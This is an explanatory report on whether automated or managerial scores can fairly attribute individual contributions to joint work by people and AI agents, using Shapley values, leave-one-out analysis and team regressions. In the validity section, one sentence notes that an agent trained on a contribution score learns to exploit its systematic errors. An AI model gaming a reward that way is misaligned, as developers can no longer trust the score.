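# Can automated systems validly attribute individual contributions to joint work?

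## What a contribution score claims, and why joint work makes the claim hard to test

A contribution score is a number meant to measure how much one member of a team contributed to what the team produced. The members may be people, AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks largely on their own), or both. Sports analysts compute such scores for players, managers write them into annual reviews, and developers compute them for the agents in a larger system. A team's joint output is a result that several members produce together and that an observer sees only as a whole, such as a loaded truck, a film or a working program.

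Any procedure that takes in data about a team can return a number for each member, whether or not the number measures anything. Economists have studied this problem for more than fifty years under the name of team production.

### Team production

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the problem its standard form in 1972, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo onto a truck. A supervisor who knows the total weight loaded cannot work out from that total how much either man added. The supervisor sees the output but not inputs such as effort and care. Neither man could have lifted the heavy crates alone, so the output also cannot be divided into separate parts, one for each man.

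Alchian and Demsetz stated that last condition in terms of a production function Z, which gives the output when two people do amounts of work X₁ and X₂. If Z is a plain sum, f(X₁) + g(X₂), each term is one person's product. In team production, Z can't be split this way because its cross-derivative ∂²Z/∂X₁∂X₂ is not zero, so the value of an extra hour from one person depends on how much the other works.

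Better surveillance would reveal the hidden inputs but would not resolve the other difficulty, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated in a 1974 essay, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, an observer can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man lays. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. Even a film of the whole day that showed every bucket and brick would not make this a fair way to measure their contributions.

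### The arithmetic with two members

The coalition value v(S) of a group S is what that subset of the team would produce without the others. A member's leave-one-out contribution is the full team's output minus what the team would produce without that member. For a team of two, A and B, whose output is zero when both are absent, there are three possible cases.

| Case | A alone | B alone | Together | Lost if A leaves | Lost if B leaves | Sum of losses |
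|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Both indispensable | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Either one suffices | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When output is additive, A's share is 10, B's is 6, and the shares sum to the team's total of 16. When both members are indispensable to an output of 100, removing either one loses all 100, so their two contributions sum to twice what the team produced. Each figure is correct as a measure of what would be lost if that one member left, but the two figures are not shares of the total.

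For two members, the leave-one-out contributions sum to v(AB) + [v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)]. The bracketed term is what the pair produces beyond what the two would produce separately. It is positive under complementarity, when one member's work is worth more in the presence of the other's, and negative when the members duplicate each other's work. The pair produces this surplus jointly, and no further observation will show which member it belongs to. A rule can assign it, as the Shapley value does by averaging a member's added output over every order in which the team could assemble. The Shapley value gives each member 50 when both are indispensable and also when either would have sufficed, although losing one member would eliminate all of the output in the first case and none in the second.

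A second obstacle is that most coalition values are never observed. A team of two has three non-empty coalitions and a team of ten has 1,023, but an ordinary working day reveals the value of only one, the full team. In *Eigenvalue productivity* (2022), Müller and Upmann propose measuring members through their pairwise effects on one another. They reject the Shapley value because observers know the output of the actual team and cannot deduce from it what every smaller group would have produced. They also object to counting goals and assists, as is usual in team sports, because this credits one player with a success that teammates set up. Absences and transfers sometimes reveal another coalition value. Supervisors at a Midwestern manufacturer watched how output changed when workers were away or on another line, according to Needham (2022), in *Managers use changes in team membership to judge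 individuals, new research shows*.

Sums above 100% also occur in real data. For each risk factor, epidemiologists compute the fraction of deaths that would not have occurred without it, which is in effect the factor's leave-one-out contribution. For deaths from esophageal cancer worldwide, a 2017 study put these fractions at 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 18.6% for high body mass, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. They add up to 115.8%, before any other cause is counted. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* reworks the figures under a list of explicit assumptions and attributes 41.9% of the deaths to the five factors acting singly, about 33% to combinations of them, and 25.4% to everything else. Epidemiologists can leave the share due to combinations undivided, but a payroll department has to divide all the money among individuals.

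A common way around this problem is to compare many teams instead of examining a single result, and to ask how much of the variation in output goes with a particular member's presence. In his essay, Lewontin mainly attacked the same approach in genetics. He argued that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population studied, so it describes that population but doesn't explain how the causes work in general. A score computed from differences between teams has the same weakness, because it can change when the mix of teammates changes, even if the member works exactly as before.

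### Four questions under one number

So far, "contribution" has meant what would be lost if a member left. People who ask for a contribution score often want something else, and a hypothetical case shows how much the possible answers can differ.

A writer and a checker prepare a technical report. The client pays nothing for a report that lacks either a writer's or a checker's work. The writer spends nine days on it and the checker spends one. The draft is better than nearly anything the firm's other writers produce, while the checking is competent and ordinary. After the check, the writer changes one figure to an incorrect value without telling anyone. The client finds the error and pays 70 instead of 100.

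- **What would the firm have lost without this member?** This is a question about a causal effect. The answer is 70 for the writer and 70 for the checker. It rests on a baseline, meaning whatever is assumed to stand in the absent member's place. Here the baseline is nothing. If an equally good checker was free that day, the checker's effect falls from 70 to 0.
- **What share is fair?** This is a question of division, and the shares have to add up to 70. Dividing by days worked gives 63 and 7. Dividing equally, on the ground that both were indispensable, gives 35 each. The data do not choose between these rules.
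- **How well did each perform, given the role?** The writer did excellently and the checker did adequately. A performance judgment takes the role as given, whereas a causal effect may be large only because the role is pivotal.
- **Who is at fault for the missing 30?** The writer alone.

The two members have equal causal effect, but the writer performed better and bears all the blame, so no single ranking of the pair captures all three results.

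The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, distinguish between causing an outcome, being responsible for it to some degree, and being to blame for it. They set a voter's degree of responsibility for an election result at 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result hinges on that voter. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter is decisive and scores 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch first, so each voter scores 1/6. Those eleven scores add up to 11/6, so they cannot be read as shares of credit. The degree of blame also depends on what the agent knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The man with that rifle has responsibility 1 and the others 0, yet each of the ten has blame 1/10. Similarly, a doctor whose drug kills a patient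 may be fully responsible but not to blame, if the doctor could not have known of the side effect. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, so even the degree of blame is not a moral verdict.

Researchers also conflate these questions. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), a set of experiments on how people assign responsibility when they work alongside an AI, groups three slider questions under responsibility attribution: on whom the outcome mainly depended, who was most responsible for it, and who should take most of the punishment. A participant could reasonably answer each question differently, and an average of the three ratings would not answer any of them.

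A trace, the recorded sequence of messages, edits and actions that produced a piece of work, can show where a sentence or decision originated. But Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a trace cannot settle whether the help was legitimate, whether it should reduce someone's professional credit, or who is accountable for the harm if the decision was bad. Those answers depend on the duties attached to the role.

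A careful score therefore comes with a statement of what it leaves out. In *From Tasks to Turns*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) measure what they call human labor contributions. They let an AI agent finish a task twice, once from a point before a human instruction and once from a later point, and compare the quality and computing cost. They warn that this comparison does not isolate the instruction's causal effect, because the agent was also working between those two points. Without that warning, a reader would probably take "contributions" to mean the causal effect.

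### Reliability and validity

Test theory has two terms for what can be wrong with a score. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same person or agent agree. In the classical model, an observed score X is the sum of a stable part T and a random error E. Reliability is the ratio Var(T)/Var(X), which testers estimate by correlating two equivalent measurements. At a reliability of 0.5, half of the variance in scores between members is noise. Reliability depends on what counts as a repetition. A member's rating may barely change if the same manager repeats it a week later, but change a great deal if a different manager gives it.

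A score is valid for a stated use to the extent that evidence supports interpreting it as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Low reliability limits validity, because a score that is mostly noise cannot track anything well, but high reliability does not establish validity. Two programs that count a programmer's lines of code will agree perfectly, even though the count may be a poor measure of the programmer's contribution. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, makes the same point about benchmarks, which can reproduce a score exactly while failing to measure much of what they are meant to. Benchmark studies often don't check for noise either. Of 445 articles on benchmarks that the survey cites, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

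A contribution score can fall short by leaving out part of a person's contribution or by measuring something other than contribution. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, asks whether an evaluation covers everything it is meant to capture or only the part that is easy to measure. A count of code changes gives no credit to a colleague who talked the team out of a bad design, and it rewards people for splitting their work into small changes. Agreement between several measures is weaker evidence than it looks because they may share a bias, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out. For example, a manager, a peer and a language model may all overrate someone's contribution because of the same polished prose.

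Contribution scores are also hard to check because, unlike a mathematics test, they usually have no answer key. A member's causal effect has a true value, but finding it requires knowing what the team would have done without that member. Developers can approximate this for AI agents with a counterfactual rerun, in which they run the same task again with one member removed, replaced or corrected. Employers can rarely do this with people. When contributions are complementary, there may be no correct answer about how to divide credit fairly until somebody chooses a principle for dividing it.

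A contribution score can be valid only for a particular use. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that the American Educational Research Association publishes with two partner bodies, calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without qualification. Suppose a score correctly identifies the agent that caused a team's failure seven times in ten. An engineer debugging the system can use it, since a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes. If a developer trains an agent on the score, random mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of runs, but the agent learns to exploit any systematic ones. Choosing an agent for a new team requires predicting how it will perform with teammates it has not worked with, and under complementarity the old score may not carry over. Pay requires shares that sum to the money available, so two contributors cannot each receive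 100 from a pot of 100. Dismissal concerns one named person and is hard to reverse, so three errors in ten would be indefensible.

### Why the question has become practical

Managers used to be able to read an employee's report and infer something about the employee. In a survey of 200 senior managers in Singapore, reported in AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), 63% said that an employee's original contribution had become harder to gauge. An employee may now use one AI tool to draft a report and another to refine it, and the supervisor cannot tell whether the employee or a tool framed the problem or caught the critical mistake. The survey's sponsor, monday.com, sells software for tracking work and so has an interest in the finding, but the theory of team production would predict the same difficulty.

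In the same survey, 87% of firms had changed how they evaluate staff before this problem was solved. Of those, 75% reward how often an employee uses AI, while 63% give more weight to critical thinking. Frequency of use is an input, so counting it doesn't measure what the employee added. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Stoller (2026) reports in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* that the security firm Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved.

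More also depends on these scores than a few years ago. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* that Adobe, Microsoft and General Electric had moved away from ranking employees against one another by the mid-2010s, but Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened the practice since 2022. In 2026 the US government permitted forced distributions, which cap how many employees may receive each rating, for the broader civil service. Ranking members of a team requires knowing how their contributions differ, and joint output conceals those differences.

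Developers of AI agents face the same problem. If a planning agent, a coding agent and a testing agent produce a broken program, the developer wants to know which one to repair. If the program is good, the developer wants to know which to reward in training and which to drop to save money. The developer can usually read every message the agents exchanged, so the inputs are much easier to observe than in Alchian and Demsetz's truck example, but the output still can't be divided into three separate contributions.

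## The Shapley value as a rule for dividing joint output

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, has become the standard rule for dividing what a group produces jointly. It takes as given how much each possible subset of the group, called a coalition, would produce on its own, and returns one share per member. The shares always add up to the group's total output, which makes the rule attractive for setting pay.

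Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained the rule through a queue. The members arrive one at a time in a random order, every order being equally likely. Each member's share is the average, over all the orders, of what that member adds to the group already there. For a team N of n members, the share of member i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

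where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

### A worked example

An engineer A, a reviewer B and an AI agent C build a software tool. Alone, A would produce something worth 20, B nothing, and C something worth 10. A and B would produce something worth 40, A and C 70, and B and C 20. All three produce a tool worth 100. The three can join the project in six orders.

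| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **50** | **15** | **35** |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too. The leave-one-out contributions, which are what each member adds when arriving last, are 80 for A, 30 for B and 60 for C, for a total of 170. C adds 10, 20, 50 or 60 depending on who is already there, and the share of 35 is an average that matches none of these amounts. The actual team would lose 60 without C.

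### The axioms and what uniqueness proves

Shapley derived the rule from four conditions, or axioms, that a fair division might have to meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full team's output.
- Symmetry: two members who add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if a team does two jobs and each group's value is the sum of its values on the two, then a member's share of the whole is the sum of that member's shares on the two jobs.

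Exactly one rule satisfies all four conditions. Most people would readily accept the first three, but many different rules satisfy those. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an alternative that gives null players nothing and splits the rest equally. It meets every condition except additivity, and in the example it would pay A, B and C 33.3 each. Additivity therefore rules out near-equal pay for everyone who helped at all. Kumar and colleagues quote a standard game theory textbook's description of this axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The practical case for additivity is that, without it, staff could gain or lose money because an accountant booked two projects as one.

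*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), whose result appeared in a journal in 1985, derives the same rule without additivity or the null player condition. It requires instead that if a change in the game leaves a member adding at least as much as before to every possible group, that member's share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that meets this requirement. The proof uses only a weaker consequence, usually called marginality, which is that a member's share depends only on what that member adds to each group. Young's requirement is easier to defend to employees than additivity because it guarantees that getting better at the job will never reduce their pay.

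Ordinary pay schemes do not satisfy all these axioms. *Measuring and Decomposing the Distance to the Shapley Wage Function* (Aguiar, Pongou and Tondji, 2016) restates them for a firm whose workers supply different numbers of hours, and finds that piece-rate pay generally violates every one. It also measures a pay scheme's distance from the Shapley value and divides that distance into a part for each axiom. The breakdown depends on whether the observer cares more about symmetry or about marginality. The calculation also requires knowing the firm's production function, which is the hard part in practice.

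Uniqueness guarantees that two people who accept the axioms and agree on the seven coalition values will arrive at the same division, but it doesn't show that those values are right. If A and C together would really have produced 50, not 70, the correct shares are 46.7 for A, 21.7 for B and 31.7 for C. The original division therefore gave B too little, even though B was not part of the misjudged pair. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms, so checking the axioms would not have exposed the error.

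Shapley warned in 1967 that a single number does not always adequately describe a group. The number is meant to be what the group can secure whatever everyone else does, and members must be able to measure their gains on a common scale and transfer them freely. Money usually provides the common scale. The first condition fails whenever absent members do more than withhold their work, for example by joining a competitor.

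### The equal split inside the formula

Any set of coalition values breaks down into surpluses, one for each group. A group's surplus is what it produces beyond the surpluses of its individual members and smaller subgroups. In the example, A produces 20 alone, B produces 0 and C produces 10. A and B together produce 40, which is 20 more than they produce separately, so the surplus of AB is 20. Similarly, AC has a surplus of 40 and BC has a surplus of 10. These six figures add up to 100, the output of all three together, so the group of three has no surplus.

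The Shapley value divides each surplus equally among the members of the group that generates it. A receives 20, plus half of the surplus with B (10) and half of the surplus with C (20), for a total of 50. B receives 10 + 5 = 15, and C receives 10 + 20 + 5 = 35.

The equal split is a fairness convention, not a measurement. The rule gives A and C 20 each from their joint surplus of 40, but a division of 30 and 10 would fit the same seven coalition values equally well. The symmetry axiom requires the equal split because A and C are equally necessary to that surplus, even if the engineer spent three weeks on the work and the agent four minutes. A firm that thinks time or risk should count has to give up this axiom and weight the split. Kumar and colleagues show that the rule can also ignore size in the setting they study, predictive models. If a prediction is the product of d independent quantities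 that average zero, each receives exactly 1/d of the credit, even when one is far larger than the others.

As the two-member cases showed, very different teams can have identical Shapley values. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves more generally that, with three or more players, one can alter the coalition values without changing any Shapley value, yet make a different order of adding the players best. A manager who used Shapley values to decide whom to hire first could therefore be badly misled.

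### The same work under another baseline

The coalition values in the example assume that C has no replacement when absent. In practice, the engineer would probably use an older, free model. Suppose that model can produce something worth 5 by itself and replaces C whenever C is absent.

| | Nothing replaces C | An older model replaces C |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 5 |
| v(A) | 20 | 60 |
| v(B) | 0 | 15 |
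| v(AB) | 40 | 85 |
| v(C), v(AC), v(BC), v(ABC) | 10, 70, 20, 100 | 10, 70, 20, 100 |
| Share of A | 50 | 66.7 |
| Share of B | 15 | 19.2 |
| Share of C | 35 | 9.2 |
| Sum of shares | 100 | 95 |

C's share falls from 35 to 9.2 between the two columns, while A's rises by 16.7 and B's by 4.2, although all three did the same work in both. The surplus that A and C generate together shrinks from 40 to 5 because A could use the older model to do most of what C does. The shares now sum to 95 because the rule divides only the improvement over the baseline, and the older model would have produced 5 on its own.

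Which column to use depends on the firm's question. A firm deciding whether to keep paying for C needs the right-hand column, because its staff would otherwise use the free model. A firm that wants to know how much of the tool came from using any AI needs the left-hand one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that explain a model's prediction by scoring its inputs (its "features"), treats sensitivity to the baseline as correct behaviour so long as the researcher states the baseline. It calls a Shapley value reported without the rule for computing v "an underdetermined quantity". The baselines also have to match across members. If an average engineer stands in for A while nothing stands in for C, the comparison between A and C partly reflects the difference in baselines.

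Someone also has to decide who counts as a member. Kumar and colleagues analyze a predictive model with a redundant input, a case that applies directly to teams. Suppose only A and B work together, producing 40, of which A's share is 30 and B's is 10. If a second reviewer joins whose work exactly duplicates B's, output stays at 40, but A's share rises to 33.3 and the two reviewers receive 3.3 each, so the total share for reviewing falls from 10 to 6.7. With other coalition values, the duplicate would raise the reviewers' combined share, which gives a participant who can register under two names a reason to do so.

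Besides replacing C, a team might do the whole job a different way. A programmer, for example, can build a feature on somebody else's library or write everything from scratch. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, ask whether fair credit should depend on such alternatives. They prove that the four axioms, extended to cover these choices, still single out the Shapley value of the route actually taken, and that the routes not taken can affect anyone's credit only through v itself.

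The Shapley value can reward a programmer for choosing a worse product. Suppose the feature is worth 15 if the programmer builds it on the library, with both indispensable, and 10 if the programmer writes it alone. The programmer gets a credit of 7.5 for using the library and 10 for working alone, so a programmer who maximizes credit will choose the worse product. Doron-Arad and Mossel show that in some cases every fair rule of this type gives the creator the most credit for the worst option, even when that option is worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one. They also construct a rule that removes the conflict by dividing the output equally among everyone who could have contributed by any route, but it gives credit to people whose work nobody used.

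### Coalition values that nobody has observed

An exact calculation for n members needs 2ⁿ coalition values, counting the empty group, or 1,048,576 for a team of twenty. Statisticians instead estimate the shares by drawing random orders of arrival, recording what each member adds in each order, and averaging each member's results. A thousand orders for a team of twenty require at most 20,000 coalition values. If each member always adds between 0 and 100, the standard error of each share is then below 1.6, whatever the size of the team.

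Sampling orders saves computing time, but it works only where somebody can evaluate any group on request. Developers of AI agents can often do that by running the subteam, and *Compositional RL* (2026) even defines a language model's strength as a teammate by its Shapley value. Employers rarely can. If A and B have never worked without C, sampling more orders does not supply v(AB). The bias from a badly chosen baseline also stays the same however many orders are sampled.

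Employers and funding bodies have records of many different teams. In *A Shapley-value Approach for Influence Attribution*, Papapetrou, Gionis and Mannila tried to score individuals from such records alone. Their datasets included 1,212 scientists and the papers they had written together, and 2,000 actors and 4,560 films. They set a group's value to the average success of its works, measured by citations for papers and by audience ratings and votes for films. If a group had no joint work, they averaged the values of its subgroups that did. If none of its members had worked together, they used the highest individual score among them. They repeated the calculation until the scores settled.

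That last step assumes that an untried team is as good as its best member, so the method assumes there is no complementarity where it has no data. Papapetrou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are not guaranteed to meet any fairness condition. They also had no independent record of who contributed what, and compared their rankings only with other rankings.

Some of the differences were large. Adam Sandler came 4th among the actors by the average success of his films and 59th by the Shapley method, while Jim Carrey went from 79th to 11th. The researchers' explanation is that Sandler's best-rated films also had strong co-stars, whereas Carrey was nearly always the strongest name in his. That is plausible, but strong actors also choose whom to work with, and a record of completed films does not separate an actor's effect from the casting. The choice of success measure also mattered.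 When the researchers weighted citations by the importance of the citing paper, the scientist ranked first by the Shapley method came 183rd by the plain average of the same measure. With simple citation counts, both methods put the same person first.

A cruder shortcut is to let v(S) be the average output of every past project that included S. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that the equivalent shortcut for predictive models gives credit to inputs that have no effect on the prediction. In one of their examples, a model squares the input y and ignores the input x. For a rare case in which both inputs equal 5, the shortcut assigns x half of the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5, because x = 5 never occurs in the data without y = 5. In a simple model they trained to predict the progress of diabetes, seven of the ten inputs had no influence on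 the prediction, but all seven received non-zero scores. Similarly, a reviewer who has only ever worked beside the firm's best engineer would get some of the credit for that engineer's work.

Members who always appear together also make rankings unstable. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining a model from a different random starting point changed which input had the highest Shapley-based score in 68% of 77 public datasets. The paper proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking drawn from a single model can be faithful to that model, stay the same across retrainings and rank every pair all at once. One solution is to average over many models and accept ties. Similarly, if two colleagues have never worked apart, their output record can at most support a tie.

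### Rival rules

Several other rules can divide the same output from the same coalition values. They give the following divisions among the engineer, the reviewer and the agent when nothing replaces C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out | 80 | 30 | 60 | 170 |
| Leave-one-out, scaled to 100 | 47.1 | 17.6 | 35.3 | 100 |
| Banzhaf value | 50 | 15 | 35 | 100 |
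| Shapley value | 50 | 15 | 35 | 100 |
| Core | 20 to 80 | 0 to 30 | 10 to 60 | 100 |

An equal split requires no coalition values, so errors in estimating them cannot affect it. Leave-one-out requires only n + 1 of them, and scaling its figures down to total 100 happens to give shares close to the Shapley values here. Scaling fails when the members can replace one another, because every figure is then zero.

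The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf devised to measure voting power, averages what a member adds to every possible group of the others. It weights each group equally and ignores the order in which members arrive. It matches the Shapley value in this example only because the three members together generate no surplus beyond those of the pairs. If three people are all indispensable to an output of 100, the Banzhaf value gives each of them 25 and leaves 25 unassigned. The unassigned amount doesn't matter for comparing members, but it means the Banzhaf value can't be used to divide a payroll.

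The core is based on bargaining and contains every division that gives each group at least as much as it could produce by itself. In the example, the Shapley division is in the core, but an equal split is not, because A and C would together receive 66.7 and could produce 70 without B. The core usually contains a wide range of divisions, and sometimes it is empty. If either of two people could produce the full 100 alone, for instance, each would have to receive all of it, which is impossible.

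When the core does give a single answer, it can be harsh. Shapley discussed a market in which a pair of gloves, one left and one right, sells for one dollar and odd gloves are worthless. If one person has a left glove and two others each have a right one, competition drives the price of right gloves to zero, and the core gives the whole dollar to the left glove's owner. The Shapley value gives that owner about 67 cents and each of the others about 17, as credit for the sales they might have made. The choice between the two rules depends on whether one thinks credit should follow scarcity, as in the core, or that people should keep some credit even when others happen to offer the same thing, as under the Shapley value.

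Stovall (2021) argues in *Fair Compensation* that the core is poorly suited to firms. Its appeal comes from the threat that a dissatisfied group will leave and produce on its own. Employees can't carry out that threat as the model describes it, because the firm owns the means of production and the employees' output elsewhere might be quite different.

Stovall compares pay rules in a firm that assigns each worker to a task so as to maximise total output. The paper's motivating case is a car dealership with good and bad shifts, and one of its numerical examples can be applied to that case. On the weekend shift, one salesperson would sell 4 cars and another would sell 5. On the weekday shift, they would sell 1 and 3. The manager maximises sales by putting the weaker seller on the weekend and the stronger one on the weekday, for a total of 7. If pay follows each person's own sales, the weaker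 seller receives 4 and the stronger one 3. Under the Shapley value, the weaker seller receives 3 and the stronger one 4. Paying people for their own sales can also mean that they earn less after improving. If the stronger seller could sell only 4 cars on the weekend and none on a weekday, the manager would give that person the weekend shift, and they would receive 4 instead of 3.

Each of the three main rules turns out to be the only one with a certain fairness property, among rules that pay out the whole output:

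- Equal split is the only symmetric rule under which pay never responds to a change in somebody's productivity that leaves the firm's total output as it was.
- Pay for own output is the only rule under which the remaining workers' pay stays the same when some colleagues leave and take their tasks with them.
- The Shapley value is the only rule with balanced impact, which means that any two workers affect each other's pay by the same amount.

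At the dealership, each seller's presence lowers the other's earnings by 1. The weaker seller would earn 4 alone but earns 3 in the pair, and the stronger one would earn 5 alone but earns 4. In the original team, the two effects are also equal, but they are gains. Under the Shapley value, C's presence raises the engineer's share by 20, from 30 to 50, and the engineer's presence raises C's by the same amount, from 15 to 35.

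All three properties sound fair, but no rule has all of them. Stovall also proves that no rule that pays out everything can guarantee that a new hire will never lower existing staff's pay. His model excludes synergies, so two workers together never produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. With synergies, pay for own output no longer has a clear basis, because a person's output depends on which colleagues are present. Balanced impact still holds for the Shapley value, whatever the coalition values are.

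### A convention for dividing, a poor explanation

The Shapley value is best defended as an agreed method of accounting. Shubik (1984) treats it in much this way in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs and Benefits*, taking up his 1962 suggestion that Shapley's axioms could be given a new interpretation. Partners who have to divide money will use some rule, and this one has several advantages. Anyone can recompute the result, people with identical contributions receive equal shares, and the rule doesn't penalise improvement. It also shifts disputes from "I deserve more" to claims such as "the two of you would have managed only 40 without me", which the partners can discuss and sometimes check. This defence is strongest when the partners accept the rule and the baseline before they know the results.

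The case for the Shapley value gets weaker when people read the shares as facts about how the output came about. Machine-learning researchers have tested that reading most thoroughly, because Shapley-based tools are a popular way to explain which inputs drove a model's prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) presents classifiers in which an input that is crucial to a prediction scores zero while an irrelevant one gets the largest score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for moderately complex models, any method whose scores are additive across models and sum to the total can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. *Feature Importance* (2023) raises the questions of what a Shapley value of 7.2 is supposed to mean and why an input's importance should depend on every possible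 smaller model.

Some of this criticism applies only to predictive models, because nobody has to pay a model's inputs. But the objection about smaller models applies fully to teams. In the worked example, a third of the arrival orders begin with the reviewer, who then has nothing to review. No manager would staff a project with only a reviewer, yet the imagined output of that project helps to set the engineer's pay. Kumar and colleagues doubt that an average over all such comparisons is a sensible summary, because people who ask for an explanation usually have one particular comparison in mind. They also cite a 2020 study in which many data scientists misunderstood what these scores represent but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

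Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding first what the score is for, and they find that once the task is concrete, evaluating the model repeatedly can beat the elaborate methods. For the firm with the AI agent, the task might be deciding whether to renew C's licence. The firm then needs to know how much output it would lose without C, which is 60 if nothing would replace the agent and 15 if the older model would. C's shares in those two cases, 35 and 9.2, would understate the loss.

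## Estimating individual effects from changes in team membership

When staff are absent or move between projects, a firm can observe the output of slightly different teams. Given enough of these changes, a statistician can estimate how much output tends to rise when a particular person is present.

### The regression

Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, writes the output of a team j with n members as

Yⱼ = λₙ(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ) + εⱼ

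Each α is one member's fixed effect, which stays the same in every team the member joins. λₙ is a scaling factor for teams of size n, and εⱼ stands for everything else that affected the result, such as luck or a difficult client. The statistician knows only each team's output and members, and looks for the values of α and λ that best fit these data.

Suppose three people have worked only in pairs. A and B produced 10, A and C produced 12, and B and C produced 8. If their effects add up (with λ set to 1), the only values that fit exactly are 7 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. But the effects might multiply instead, as when a flaw in one person's part lowers the value of everyone else's. In that case, the only positive values that fit exactly are about 3.87 for A, 2.58 for B and 3.10 for C.

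| | Additive model | Multiplicative model |
|---|---|---|
| Output of AB, AC, BC | 10, 12, 8 | 10, 12, 8 |
| Predicted output of all three | 15 | 31 |
| Lost if A leaves the trio | 7 | 23 |
| Lost if B leaves the trio | 3 | 19 |
| Lost if C leaves the trio | 5 | 21 |
| Shapley shares of A, B, C | 47%, 20%, 33% | 38%, 29%, 33% |

Both models rank A first and B last, but the loss from B's departure is 3 in one and 19 in the other. A bonus pool split according to Shapley values would pay B almost 50% more under the multiplicative model than under the other.

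Watching all three work together once would not necessarily show which model is right. If they produced 31, the additive model could still fit with a scaling factor of about 2.07 for trios. A better test is to compare more teams of the same size. Suppose a fourth person, D, joins and produces 14 with A. The additive model then predicts 10 for B and D, and the multiplicative model predicts 9.3. If a pair's daily output varies with a standard deviation of 3, the firm would need about 80 days of B and D working together to tell these predictions apart, even if it knew the other pairs' averages exactly.

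### Rotation and assignment

The regression cannot separate the effects of two people who always work together. If A and B produce 10 as a pair and 15 whenever C joins them, C's effect is 5. But any split of the 10 between A and B, such as 7 and 3 or 10 and 0, fits the data equally well, and more observations of the same two teams would not help.

Fixed roles cause a similar problem even when people rotate. If every team in a firm has one writer and one checker, the firm can learn which writers are better than other writers, but adding 5 to every writer's effect and subtracting 5 from every checker's leaves all the predictions unchanged. The firm therefore cannot compare a writer with a checker unless some people work alone, in other combinations or in both roles.

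A person's estimated effect can also depend on projects the person took no part in. In an example from Bonhomme, workers 3 and 5 each complete a project alone, so their effects can be estimated directly. Worker 4's effect can then be estimated from a project by workers 3 and 4, worker 2's from a project by 2, 4 and 5, and worker 1's from a project by 1 and 2. Luck in any of the five projects changes worker 1's score, although worker 1 took part in only one. If team size makes no difference and luck is equally variable on every project, the typical error in that score is √5 (about 2.2) times the typical effect of luck on a single project.

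Bias from how people are assigned to projects is harder to deal with because the record may show no sign of it. In the example of the three pairs, A's additive effect was 7. If the manager sends A only to projects that would come out 4 lower than usual whoever worked on them, the pairs produce 6, 8 and 8, and the regression gives A an effect of 3, the same as B's. Years of further data would not correct this error if the manager kept assigning people this way.

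To avoid this error, Bonhomme requires that who joins a team be unrelated to the project's other advantages and difficulties, after accounting for the members' abilities. Strong people may team up with each other, but nobody may choose a project because they already know it will go well. Bonhomme calls the condition restrictive, and many firms would violate it deliberately by sending their best engineer to the client most likely to leave. The basic model also assumes that people's abilities don't change during the period and that people don't work better together as they get to know each other.

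### Substitutions in team sport

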